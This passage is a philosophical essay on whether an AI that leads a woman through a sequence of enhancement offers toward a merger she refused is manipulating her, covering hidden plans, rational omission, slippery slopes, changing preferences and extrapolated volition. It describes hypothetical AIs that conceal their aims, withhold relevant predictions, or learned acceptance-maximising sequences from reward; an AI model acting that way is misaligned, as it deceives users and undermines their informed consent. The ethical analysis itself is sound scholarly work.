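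The charge of manipulation is weakest when the earlier treatments have taught her something relevant to the merger, because she may then have a better reason to accept than she had before. On most of the accounts, the AI would not be manipulating her. On Klenk's account it still might be, since it may have been as indifferent to her reasons as the politician was to the environment. On the hidden-influence account it would be if she doesn't know why it offered those treatments. The AI can also mislead her with real results if it chooses treatments whose results are easy to predict in order to win her trust.

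So two women could receive identical offers on the same dates and accept the merger for different reasons. One might accept because she has learned that she tolerates implants well, and the other because she can't face saying no after saying yes three times. On Noggle's recent account, the series has manipulated at most the second woman.

An AI can act manipulatively toward someone without actually manipulating them. In the earlier example, 33 out of 100 people accept the merger after a series of offers and 24 accept it after a single full description. If the order made nobody refuse who would otherwise have accepted, it changed the answer of about 9 people. Some of those 9 may have changed their minds for good reasons, and only the rest accepted because the arrangement misled or pressured them. But Noggle's 1996 account defines manipulation as an attempt, so if the AI chose the order hoping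 to exploit people's mistakes, it acted manipulatively toward all 100, including the 67 who refused.

### True statements and a hidden plan

The simplest defence of the AI is that it never says anything false. Each offer accurately describes a treatment, its risks and its likely benefits, and the woman can accept or refuse it.

But people can mislead with true statements by leaving something out. In another of Noggle's 1996 examples, a charity collects money for a good cause without mentioning that much of it pays for overheads, including large salaries for the fundraisers. He counts deliberately omitting relevant facts as manipulation because it keeps a person from attending to something that matters to her decision.

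Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, examines a subtler kind of omission. Anna is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some true facts about fetal development that Bob would take as evidence against her view. She thinks he would be wrong to do so, and for that reason she doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation, and it has five conditions:

1. The persuader wants the other person to accept a claim.
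2. She believes that the claim is true and justified.
3. She knows some true information that he might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves it out because she fears it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

An honest AI could meet all five. Suppose it sincerely believes the memory implant is good for the woman. It also plans to offer her the merger again afterwards, and predicts that the implant will make her more likely to accept. It considers this irrelevant to whether the implant is worth having. Every statement in its offer is true, but it leaves out the plan and the prediction because it expects that she would refuse the implant if she knew about them.

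A defender of the AI could answer that its plans are not a fact about the implant, which works equally well whatever the AI offers next. That is true of the implant's effect on her memory. But the implant also affects how she is likely to answer a later question, and she has already said how she wants to answer it. A doctor would mention that a drug made people more likely to gamble, even though each bet would be the patient's own decision. And in Breakey's view, Anna isn't entitled to decide for Bob which facts are relevant. She can tell him the facts and why she thinks they're unimportant, and he can make up his own mind.

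Breakey allows a persuader to concentrate on her best arguments when she doesn't have time to cover everything, but this excuse for omissions weakens when people talk at length or repeatedly. An AI that has made someone offers for five years has had plenty of chances to mention where the offers were leading.

Whether the offers are manipulative also depends on what the woman has reason to expect. Jurors know that courts keep some evidence from them, and customers know that a salesman won't volunteer his product's weaknesses, so they can look for that information elsewhere. If the AI introduces itself as an enhancement company's sales agent, she should expect it to have something bigger to sell, but she has much less reason to suspect this if it calls itself her health adviser. Breakey sees a similar ambiguity in medicine, because patients may expect a doctor both to promote a treatment and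 to tell them everything they would want to know. When two people understand the conversation differently, the persuader can manipulate the other without realising it.

Breakey also proposes a "sunlight test", which a practice fails if it works only when the other person doesn't understand or consent to it. This is close to Strudler's idea, and researchers could turn it into an experiment. They could explain the whole plan, including the reason for the order of the offers, to a random half of the people about to receive a series, and then make both halves the same offers. Suppose again that 33% of the uninformed group accept the merger, compared with 24% of people who get a single full description. If 32% of the informed group accept it, the order works about as well when people know the plan. If only 25% do, nearly all of the order's effect depended on people not knowing the plan. The second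 result wouldn't be conclusive, though, because some people might refuse out of annoyance at learning there was a plan for them.

So honesty about each offer isn't enough, because an AI can describe all four treatments perfectly without revealing that somebody has arranged the offers to lead to the merger.

### Four AIs that make the same offers

Four hypothetical AIs each provide the same treatments in the same order, starting with help with sleep and ending with the merger. They all describe each treatment truthfully and differ only in why the treatments come in that order.

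The AI that wants the woman to merge and keeps this to itself is the easiest to condemn. It influences her in a way she can't easily discover, and it withholds something it knows she would consider important. It also fits Radim Belohrad's view that manipulators always present intentions that differ from their real ones, because it presents itself as helping her to sleep. It may want her to sleep well, but that isn't why it made the offer when it did. Its conduct counts as manipulation on every account except the pressure account and the simplest version of the bypassing account.

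Another AI wants her to merge and says so at the start. It tells her that it thinks she was wrong to refuse, that it intends to ask her again, and that it expects her to be more willing after some smaller treatments. This removes the hidden plan and most of the case against the AI, but manipulation can also be open. A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone makes no secret of what he wants. An AI that has announced its aim could still remind her how far she has come, or make refusal unpleasant. One announcement may also not be enough, because when the fourth offer arrives five years later, she may no longer connect it with what the AI told her at the start.

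The hardest case is an AI that has no aim but learned the pattern in training, where sequences of offers that led to more acceptances earned more reward. Many philosophers think that manipulation requires intention. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, cite Marcia Baron's observation that it would be strange to apologise for manipulating someone by saying you hadn't realised you were doing it. But Baron thinks it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how you get them to do it, even without a deliberate plan to mislead them. Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who makes her neglectful relatives feel guilty by giving them extravagant presents. Joan doesn't consciously intend this, yet she seems to be manipulating them.

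Philosophers have proposed several ways of applying this to machines. Some say that a system without intentions manipulates people only in a loose sense, or that its influence only resembles manipulation. One chapter that Jongepier and Klenk summarise in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* treats the manipulation that comes from maximising users' engagement as an emergent phenomenon that nobody in particular intended. Klenk's own chapter, *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, starts from the person being manipulated and argues that technology can manipulate people whether or not it has intentions, because what makes someone's behaviour manipulated is that an injustice explains it.

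Another approach is to look for carelessness in the people who built the system. This seems the most useful approach to the enhancement series, because somebody decided to reward acceptances and could have checked why some orders of offers led to more of them. If the company noticed that people who had refused the merger were accepting it at the end of long series, and didn't ask why, it was reckless in Baron's sense. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the pattern, it is less clear that anybody manipulated her. Even then, she may have accepted for bad reasons, which matters to her whoever is to blame.

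The fourth AI only answers requests. The woman asks for help with her sleep, and later with her memory. She reads about implants and asks for one, and two years later she asks about the merger. Her self-image may have shifted and her fear may have faded just as much as in the other cases, so she may be making the same mistakes. But nobody arranged the steps or manipulated her. People can make these mistakes in ordinary life, as each choice leads to the next.

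An AI of this kind can still influence her through its answers. If it always mentions implants first when she asks about memory, it has begun to steer her. It can also say too little. Baron describes manipulativeness as one extreme in how people influence others, and failing to offer advice that might help as the other. An AI that remembers her firm refusal but doesn't mention it when she asks to merge may be at the second extreme.

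### Teachers, doctors and physiotherapists

Many respectable people lead others in small steps. After a knee operation, a physiotherapist asks her patient to bend the joint a little, then to stand, and weeks later to climb stairs. She starts with something easy partly because early success keeps patients willing to continue, and she may not describe the worst week on the first day. Teachers introduce fractions before algebra, and doctors often raise a dose gradually. None of them describes the whole plan before every step. If the enhancement series is manipulation, their work seems to be manipulation too.

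Cohen would accept much of this. He counts many small kindnesses as manipulation, such as calming a nervous guest without her noticing, and concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad. But the physiotherapist does differ from the AI. Her patient came to her because he wanted to walk, so he shares the goal. The order of the exercises also has a physical basis, since he can't climb stairs before he can stand.

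A useful test is whether a step would still come at the same point if it had no effect on the person's willingness to continue. Bending the knee would still come first. Help with sleep may be worth having for its own sake, but the merger doesn't medically require it, so its only role there is to make the woman more likely to accept. The implant is a mixed case because it might also prepare her body for the later operation.

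Gradual care isn't always innocent either. A physiotherapist who hides how painful the last month will be, because patients who know tend to give up, meets Breakey's conditions if she sincerely thinks the treatment is worthwhile. She may have a good excuse, but an adult patient who found out could reasonably resent it. Breakey is more lenient about teaching children, because their right to decide for themselves is weaker and a good education eventually enables them to judge the teacher's choices. An AI that led adults toward a merger could not use the teacher's excuse unless it also made them better able to judge the merger.

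The programme for smokers who don't intend to quit is a harder case, because the counsellors hope for something their clients don't yet want. Whether it is manipulative depends largely on whether they say so. If they tell a smoker at the outset that they would like him to quit eventually, and that they will help with his diet either way, he knows what they hope for and can use their help as he likes.

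A defender of the AI could also point out that offers have to come in some order. A surgeon describing an operation faces the same problem. He can say that 90% of patients survive or that 10% die, and even if he says both, he has to say one first. If some influence is unavoidable, it may seem unfair to blame anyone for it. The Stanford entry answers with the example of Jones, who is riding a packed subway car to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into people. He uses this as cover to knock a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Jones is still to blame for doing that, even though some bumping was inevitable.

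However, if every order influences the woman somehow, an AI that knows the effects can't avoid choosing among them, and it would be strange for a good adviser to pick at random. A teacher who knows that one order of topics confuses students ought to use another. So what matters is the AI's reason for choosing an order. It could go by how urgently the woman needs each offer, what medicine requires, what would help her understand later offers, or her own preference. Any of these would be a better reason to give her than that the order makes her more likely to merge.

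Many people also prefer gradual change, with good reason, since small steps let them find out how a treatment suits them and stop if it doesn't. But someone can only prefer to move slowly toward a goal if they already have that goal. The woman could hear about the whole path and then decide to take it one step at a time, so a preference for small steps gives the AI no reason to hide where they lead.

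The exception is a person who doesn't want to know. A nervous patient might ask his surgeon to spare him the details and just tell him what to do next. He then knows that the surgeon is leaving things out, so Breakey's fifth condition isn't met and his ignorance is his own choice. The AI could offer the woman the same arrangement, but it would have to tell her that the omitted details included a plan to offer the merger again.

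### When manipulation is wrong, and whether she has consented

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong overall. A common view is that it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. Another is that it is usually wrong but sometimes entirely innocent, as when a footballer fools a goalkeeper. Baron combines the two views.

Good results don't settle the matter. In another of Noggle's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. He seems justified, since he is protecting something she chose. Even so, it would have been better to help her without manipulation if he could. The AI in the merger case has a weaker excuse, because it is working against the woman's decision. It could say that the merger will be good for her, but she disagreed after careful thought.

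An AI can also treat her badly without manipulating her. Suppose she has asked it to stop arguing for the merger, but it openly continues every morning, with accurate facts and sound reasoning. It doesn't trick her, and it appeals only to reasons, but it still wrongs her because she is entitled to decide the matter and to have some peace.

Philosophers also disagree about what makes manipulation wrong when it is wrong. Many say it undermines autonomy, a person's ability to run her own life. Sarah Buss replies that a manipulated person still makes her own choice, and that much manipulation, including some in courtship, is harmless or even valuable. Sophie Gibert thinks manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right. On her view, critics of the series would need to say which right the AI had violated. This could plausibly be a patient's right to information relevant to her treatment.

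In medicine, the practical question is whether consent is valid. Faden, Beauchamp and King helped establish the view that a patient's consent must be free of manipulation as well as coercion. A 2013 argument by Cohen is less strict. According to Blumenthal-Barby's *On Nudging and Informed Consent*, it holds that doctors may take advantage of a patient's faulty reasoning as long as they don't deceive him. One of its premises is that the resulting preferences still count because they are the patient's actual preferences. Blumenthal-Barby calls this premise and three others undefended.

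Acting on the woman's consent does need a defence in this case. By the time the AI offers the merger, she may want it. But if she wants it only because she has misread what her earlier choices revealed about her, her preference depends on a mistake that somebody could point out to her. A surgeon who knew about the mistake could hardly treat her signature as sufficient. Small mistakes don't usually invalidate consent, and a customer who agrees to a haircut after some flattery has still consented. But there is more reason to check for mistakes when a procedure is serious and permanent.

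Some consents in a series can be valid when others are not. Her agreement to have help with her sleep is probably valid even if the AI had a hidden plan, because she understood the treatment and got what she wanted. Her agreement to the implant is more doubtful if she would have refused had she known what the AI expected to follow. Whether her agreement to the merger is valid depends mostly on why she gave it. She can give valid consent even to a manipulative AI, for example if she has real evidence that the operation is safer for her than she had feared. Her consent can also rest on a serious mistake when the AI has only answered her requests.

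Before going ahead, a surgeon therefore has to ask the woman why she changed her mind, even if he knows the AI behaved well. If she says she was afraid of the surgery and no longer is, that answers her old objection, provided it was her only one. If she says it would be silly to stop now, he has good reason to wait.

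## When small consents lead to an outcome the person refused

Suppose the woman shows the surgeon that she wants the merger, understands it, and isn't agreeing just because she has come this far. She also remembers refusing it. Each offer suited her when she accepted it, but together they have led her to something she once turned down after careful thought.

This could happen because her preferences were never consistent, because they changed along the way, or because her refusal was a mistake. Here, her "first self" is the woman when she refused, and her "later selves" are the same woman when she accepted the offers.

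### The self-torturer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the general problem, in which a series of choices serves a person badly although each one seems to serve her well. Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) gives the best-known example. A man wears a device that sends an electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 to 1,000, and each week he can stay where he is or move up one setting and receive $10,000. He can never go back. Since he can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, he always prefers to move up. By setting 1,000 he is in so much pain that he would gladly return all $10 million to switch the device off.

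The man's preferences never change. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on, but also 0 to 1,000, so his preferences are circular. Quinn thought most people are like this in some way. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes his example of eating, where one more bite never makes anyone look fatter but many bites do.

One reply is that the man misjudges some of the steps. Philosophy, et cetera (2011), a philosophy blog, points out that neighbouring settings can't all feel the same, because then 0 would feel the same as 1,000. Some steps must hurt him even though he can't tell. If the pain of going from 0 to 1,000 outweighs $10 million for him, and that pain is the sum of what each step adds, then the average step adds pain that outweighs the $10,000 he gets for it. At least one step is therefore a bad bargain. He would do better to compare each setting with 0 than with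 the setting he has just left.

Quinn's own solution was for the man to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. Sergio Tenenbaum, whose talk on the puzzle appears in The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do* (2009), argued for what he called non-segmentation. On this view, the man may stop at some setting when he faces the whole series, even though he should move up if that step were the only choice he would ever have.

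A series of enhancements could work like this if each one made the woman less attached to her friends, but by too little for her to notice. At the end she would want her old life back. This is the easiest case to judge because she thinks the outcome is bad both before the first enhancement and after the last, even though the AI can say that she agreed to every step.

### Preferences that change along the way

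It is harder to judge a series that leaves her pleased. Imagine five steps, from ordinary life at stage 0 to the merger at stage 5, and suppose that each step changes what she wants. The self at stage i gives stage j a value of

10 − (j − i − 1)²

so she always likes best the stage one step ahead of her, and likes other stages less the further they are from it.

| Who is judging | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
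|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First self (stage 0) | 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 1 | −6 |
| Stage-1 self | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Stage-2 self | 1 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Stage-3 self | −6 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Stage-4 self | −15 | −6 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Stage-5 self | −26 | −15 | −6 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

Each self rates her current life 9 and the next step 10, so every step looks like an improvement when she takes it. But the first self rates the merger −6, so she would refuse it as a single offer. The stage-5 self rates the merger 9 and her old life −26, so she would be horrified to go back.

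She is also no more satisfied at the end than she was at the start. She expects each step to add a point, but once she has settled in, her preferences have changed and she rates her new life a 9, as she did the old one.

She reaches stage 5 only because she doesn't look ahead. Suppose she knows how her preferences will change, and stays put whenever two options are equally good. At stage 4 she would go on to the merger at stage 5. At stage 3 she knows that accepting the next offer would lead there, and since she values stages 3 and 5 equally, she stops. At stage 2 she would therefore move to stage 3 and stay there. At stage 1 she knows that accepting would take her to stage 3, which she values no more than stage 1, so she stops. At stage 0 she can therefore safely accept the first offer and end up at stage 1, which she likes best. If she breaks the ties differently, she may end up at stage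 0 or stage 2, but never past stage 2.

Few people can predict their own future preferences this well. An AI that could predict them might tell her what it predicts, and she could then take the early benefits and stop.

### A refusal that was a mistake

Her refusal might also have rested on a false belief. Perhaps she thought, wrongly, that people who merge stop recognising their families. In that case, the series of offers has led her to something she would have wanted from the start if she had known the facts.

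| Why she ended up at an endpoint she had refused | How she feels at the end | What her first self says once she knows the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Her preferences ran in a circle | She wishes she had stopped earlier | No |
| Her preferences changed | She is glad | No |
| Her refusal was a mistake | She is glad | Yes |

Her approval at the end therefore shows that she isn't like the self-torturer, but it doesn't show whether the series corrected a mistake or changed what she wanted. To find out, someone would have had to correct the mistake and ask her again before the series began. Researchers could still try this with other people who had refused for the same reason. An AI that thinks she was mistaken can also tell her so before it offers her anything.

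### Drifting into a big decision

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought ordinary decision theory can't handle choices that change the person who makes them. In *Big Decisions*, she compares the theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. An early German abstract of her work, *Opting*, contrasts opting, which means knowingly making such a choice, with converting and with drifting, where events carry a person along. People who drift make many small decisions and find out afterwards that their lives have changed.

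The woman made a deliberate choice when she considered the merger and refused it. The series of offers replaces that decision with a gradual drift into the merger through small consents, and someone else directs the drift.

Ullmann-Margalit also tells of a man who put off having children because he didn't want to become boring like his friends who were parents. He eventually had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. It would be odd to say that he had been harmed, but also odd to tell his earlier self that he had no reason to worry, since what he feared did happen.

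L. A. Paul made this problem famous with her work on transformative experiences, which teach someone what she couldn't have learned otherwise and change what she cares about. In her best-known example, a person can become a vampire, and all her friends who have done it say it's wonderful. She can't imagine what it's like, and she can't tell whether her friends discovered something good or whether vampires simply enjoy being vampires. According to Oxford University Press's blog (2021), Paul argues that there may be no satisfactory reasons for such a choice under the usual assumptions of decision theory. She suggests that people can still choose according to whether they want to find out what the new life is like and who they would become. In the merger case, the woman has already decided that she doesn't want to find out.

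Another Oxford University Press post discusses which values should count when someone decides whether to adopt a child: the values she has now, the values she would have later, or some compromise. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew defends a compromise that gives some weight to past, present and future values.

Which stage comes out best depends on how much weight each self gets. If all six selves in the table count equally, stages 3 and 4 come out best, with an average of about 6.8, and the merger gets 4.8. But if she stops at stage 1, her later selves never exist, and it isn't obvious why their judgments should count. If only the selves she would have been by each stage can judge it, stage 1 comes out best, with 9.5.

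Counting every possible self also lets the AI influence the result by adding steps. If it extended the series to twenty steps of the same kind, there would be more later selves to satisfy, and the best compromise among all the selves would move from stage 3 or 4 to stage 11, even though the first self would still like stage 1 best.

### How slippery slopes work

Lawyers have studied a similar problem in politics. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American law professor Eugene Volokh examined how one acceptable law can make a worse one more likely. He later serialised the article on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, where *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022) uses marijuana as an example. Voters can keep the drug legal, ban it but enforce the ban lightly, or ban it and enforce the ban harshly. Some voters' first choice is to keep it legal, but once it is banned, they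 want the police to enforce the ban properly.

With made-up figures, the voters might divide like this:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Legal | Light ban | Harsh ban |
| 20% | Legal | Harsh ban | Light ban |
| 25% | Light ban | Legal | Harsh ban |
| 35% | Harsh ban | Light ban | Legal |

The light ban beats legality 60% to 40%, and the harsh ban then beats the light one 55% to 45%. Yet 65% would have chosen legality over the harsh ban in a direct vote. The majority's preferences are circular, much like the self-torturer's, even though each voter's preferences are consistent and nobody changed their mind.

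One person's conflicting wishes may combine a little like votes in an election. Her wish for a better memory and her dislike of half-finished projects might together overcome an objection that would have led her to reject the merger in a direct comparison.

Some of Volokh's other mechanisms do involve people changing their minds. People may infer from a law's existence that the reasons behind it are sound, and then accept further laws that rest on the same reasons. This resembles self-perception, except that they draw the conclusion from society's past choices rather than their own. Adopting a moderate measure also makes the next step look less extreme. A total ban on handguns looks extreme next to a ban on small, cheap ones, but once the narrower ban is law, the total ban becomes a middle option between that and banning all firearms. An AI could use the same effect by mentioning the merger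 alongside something more radical, such as moving the woman's mind into a computer altogether.

Volokh also observes that someone who fights hard over a small measure can look like an extremist if nobody expects the measure to lead to anything bigger. If the woman refused help with her memory because it might one day lead her to merge with a machine, her friends might think she was being paranoid. She would find it easier to explain her refusal if the AI had told everyone what the offers were leading to.

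People often take one step and stop, and most series of enhancements might end the same way. These mechanisms explain how a series can lead someone further than she wanted to go, but they don't show how often that happens.

### Gandhi and the fence

A person who knows that her preferences will shift can try to bind herself in advance. The blogger Scott Alexander explains this in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts because he could give the money to charity and would hardly be dangerous with 99% of his pacifism. Then he gets the same offer again.

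The original Gandhi might be willing to take five pills and stop at 95% of his pacifism. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is already 5% less pacifist and would be comfortable going down to 90%. If every version of Gandhi accepts a further 5% loss, he ends up a murderer, which the original Gandhi would have refused to become for any amount of money.

Refusing the first pill would be safe, but Gandhi would give up $5 million for nothing. Alexander suggests that Gandhi should instead swear to stop at five, or give his most valued possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. He calls the boundary a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on a point that stands out from the alternatives.

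In the table above, the first self does best by binding herself to stop at stage 1. That gives her 10 by her own standards, compared with 9 if she refuses everything and −6 if she ends up at the last stage. The woman might choose a more natural boundary, such as accepting nothing that surgeons can't remove. That would be easier to keep than a limit on the number of treatments, because she could tell at once whether an offer crossed it.

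A plan also helps the self-torturer, and he can justify it more easily than Gandhi can justify his fence, because his later selves agree with him that setting 1,000 is terrible. Gandhi's later selves would prefer to move the fence, so the original Gandhi has to overrule them. A fence can also trap a person in a mistake. If the woman refused the merger because of a false belief and then made it impossible to reconsider, she would lose a merger she would have wanted once she knew the truth. She could avoid this by binding herself against further offers while staying free to ask about the merger.

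### What she would want if she knew more

The AI's best defence is that the woman as she was before the offers isn't the right judge either. It might say that her extrapolated preferences, meaning what she would want if she were better informed and more reflective, favour the merger. If so, the offers led her to something she already wanted, in a deeper sense, without realising it.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) developed the idea as a goal for a very powerful AI. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions without helping him. If he knew the facts, he would ask for box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition.

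For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky proposed extrapolating what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. He knew that this could lead a long way from anyone's present views, so he described three ways in which an extrapolation can become less reliable:

- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now.
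- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is.
- *Muddle* is how far her wishes contradict each other.

Fred's wish for box B is a short distance from what he wants now, because he would agree as soon as someone told him where the diamond was. The merger might be much further from what the woman wants now, which is a problem for the AI's defence. If she would readily agree once she heard the facts, the AI could tell her the facts and wouldn't need the series of offers. If she would still refuse, its claim about what she "really" wants depends on a long and uncertain extrapolation.

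Yudkowsky also thought that such an AI should be much slower to act on a distant "yes" than on a distant "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, though it may be a good reason not to let anyone destroy cheesecake. He later moved these rules out of the core of his proposal, but their reasoning still applies to the merger. An extrapolation in which she opposed the merger would deserve more attention than one in which she favored it.

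Yudkowsky was even stricter about dealings between people. In his view, if Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", that settles the matter. He believed that different precautions apply to a superintelligence, which might predict people far better than they can predict each other. But Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* says the proposal should be attempted only with extreme confidence that the AI can be aligned with such a complicated goal, so an AI that a company has rewarded for selling mergers is a poor candidate.

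The AI could draw a better reply from Paul's argument that some things can only be learned by experience. The series may teach the woman something that no description could. But the earlier treatments show her little of what merging would be like. If the AI could design a small, removable sample of the merger, it could openly offer her that as a trial of what she refused.

### Whether the series discovers her preference or produces it

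Extrapolation may also fail to give a single answer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) that a person could become fully informed and still end up with different values depending on the order in which she read the same books and had the same experiences.

In one of Carlsmith's examples, a novel reliably turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too, and that he would be grateful afterwards. He can't tell whether the book would show him something true about what he values or just brainwash him, and knowing that he would be grateful doesn't help. Carlsmith writes that "self-ratification is too cheap". A process that turned someone into a fanatic could easily leave him convinced that it had opened his eyes.

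A reader who commented on the essay suggested, as a remedy, that people take "baby steps each of which ratifies the next", which Carlsmith thought was reasonable. But every self in the table approves of the next step, and the first self still ends up somewhere she hates. The reader also expected the method to lose its value after a few steps, once it had fixed the most obvious problems. On that view, the method supports help with her sleep much more strongly than the merger.

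*Mahatma Armstrong* (Armstrong, 2013) presented a similar sequence as a warning about extrapolated volition. The discussion that followed turned to where such a sequence goes wrong, and Yudkowsky imagined an AI asking which step is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. Those questions are difficult to answer if each step really is an improvement by the standards of the person taking it. Tenenbaum's answer to the self-torturer works here too, since a series can be wrong even though none of its steps would be wrong alone.

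Others suggested checking each new stage with the original person as well as with the previous self. In the table, this would stop the series before stage 3, the first stage that the original person values less than her present life. But nobody could then outgrow their starting values. For example, a committed racist would reject any extrapolation of himself that wasn't racist. One commenter proposed a compromise that limited extrapolation to two or three steps from the original person, and possibly allowed more later.

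She may also have no hidden preference for the offers to reveal. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, ask whether people facing such choices have any preferences to begin with. If she has none, the offers can only help to create them.

Researchers could get some evidence of how much the route shapes the decision by leading similar people to it in different ways. One group might begin with treatments, another with long conversations with people who had merged, and another with people who had refused. If about 60% of every group accepted and stayed glad they had, the answer would seem to come from the people themselves rather than the route. If 80% accepted after one route and 20% after another, the route would be shaping much of the answer.

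Finding that different routes lead to the same outcome wouldn't be conclusive, though. Armstrong pointed out that if a process leads people with very different starting values to the same few outcomes, the outcomes may depend more on the process than on the people. Someone replied that those people might instead have discovered an objective moral truth. To support the AI's defence, the evidence should show that outcomes depend little on the route and heavily on people's original values.

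### Reasons to doubt the refusal

People often refuse changes just because they are changes. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, call this status quo bias, an irrational preference for something because it preserves the present state of affairs. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. About 60% of those with reliable service preferred to keep it at its current price, and about 58% of those with unreliable service preferred to keep theirs. Only around 6% in each group chose what the other group had.

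The reversal test is for people who think that raising something, such as human intelligence, would be bad. They must say whether lowering it would also be bad. Anyone who thinks both changes would be bad believes that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it, which would be a remarkable coincidence. They then need to explain why, and if they can't, status quo bias is a likely reason for their view.

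In a stronger version, a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain. Doctors restore people to normal with a permanent enhancement. Years later the poison disappears, and people will become cleverer than they ever were unless someone interferes. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the case for the enhancement is strong even without the poison, since the result is the same.

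They even imagine repeating the story many times, until intelligence is far higher than today, and ask at which point people should have stopped. If everyone judges each round by the same standard, a series of improvements must itself be an improvement. It need not be if the rounds also change the standard, as the steps in the table do.

The test gives the woman a good reason to question a refusal of memory support, because it would be strange if her memory happened to be exactly as good as it should be. It gives her much less reason to question a refusal of the merger. Bostrom and Ord accept that the test is less decisive for very large changes, and that a radical enhancement might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the person she was. They compare this with growing up, which changes children profoundly without being bad for them. They are also mainly concerned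 with whether enhancement would have good consequences overall, while she is deciding what to do with her own mind and can reasonably give weight to what she is attached to. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that they overlook a way to justify the status quo, and that their test is useful in fewer situations than they think.

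She also seems to pass the test. She has accepted a better memory and refuses only the merger, so she doesn't believe her present abilities are perfect. Her first self in the table likewise rates a small change as better than none and a large one as much worse.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar defends this combination. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues against radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond what is now possible for humans. He thinks much of what people value depends on being human, and that they could lose their connection to it by becoming something else. The enhanced person might love her new life, but Agar thinks this gives an ordinary human little reason to become her. He is also wary of replacing the brain with machinery, because nobody can be sure the result would be conscious. If it weren't, the person would have died, even though the machine would still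 behave like her and say it was pleased with the change.

An enthusiast could answer that our ancestors would have said the same about becoming human. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are, unable to foresee music, poetry or science. We are glad that their descendants changed, but we are the result of that change, so our approval has the same weakness as the vampires'.

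### What her refusal still counts for

Status quo bias is as much a reason to discount her later approval as it is to discount her refusal. The electricity customers preferred whatever service they already had, and a woman who has merged might prefer being merged for the same reason. The first self and the stage-5 self in the table both rate their own lives a 9. She would probably also have been glad if she had stayed as she was.

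Her approval is better evidence if, like a good reason for consenting, it addresses her old objection. "I no longer care about the things I was afraid of losing" doesn't address it, because that is exactly the change she wanted to avoid. Another sign, which Carlsmith discusses, is whether the same method would have worked whatever it was used to promote. If an AI could use a series of offers to make people equally glad to merge or to give up technology altogether, their gladness would be weak evidence about how good either life is. But he notes that this test isn't perfect, since people also grow to love whichever town they are raised in.

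If she comes to want the merger through her own experience and reflection, her earlier refusal shouldn't stop her, even though it was carefully considered. Nor should anyone reverse the merger against her wishes because she would once have hated it.

The AI is in a different position, because it chooses the series of offers before the later selves exist. When it makes the first offer, the only person it can ask is the woman who has just said no. It can't claim permission from someone its own plan will create, just as the novel's publisher couldn't claim the altruist's permission because the altruist would be grateful afterwards. Parents do shape their children's future values without asking, but a young child has no considered view to overrule.

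If the AI thinks she was mistaken, it can tell her what she got wrong. If she hears the argument and still disagrees, the AI isn't entitled to lead her to feel differently just because it predicts that it could.

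## What a fair series of offers would require

The woman who refused the merger still sleeps badly, and an AI that stopped offering her anything would not help her. Several safeguards could let her keep the benefits of the early offers while protecting her refusal. Each interferes with some of the ways one offer influences the answer to the next, but a few could make her more likely to accept the merger.

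### Describing the whole path first

Before the first step, the AI could tell her which treatments it might offer, that the merger is among them, and why it would offer them in that order. This would leave no hidden plan. It should also weaken the effect of self-perception, at least if the AI admits that it is starting with sleep because almost everyone accepts it. It would do much less about habituation, since she can get used to an implant even if she knows beforehand that she will.

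An AI that picks each offer after hearing her last answer has no fixed list to show her. It can still tell her which endpoints it might offer, what its company rewards it for, and whether people who accept the implant become more likely to merge. If the AI learned its pattern of offers in training, it may not know the last of these, and the company would have to measure it.

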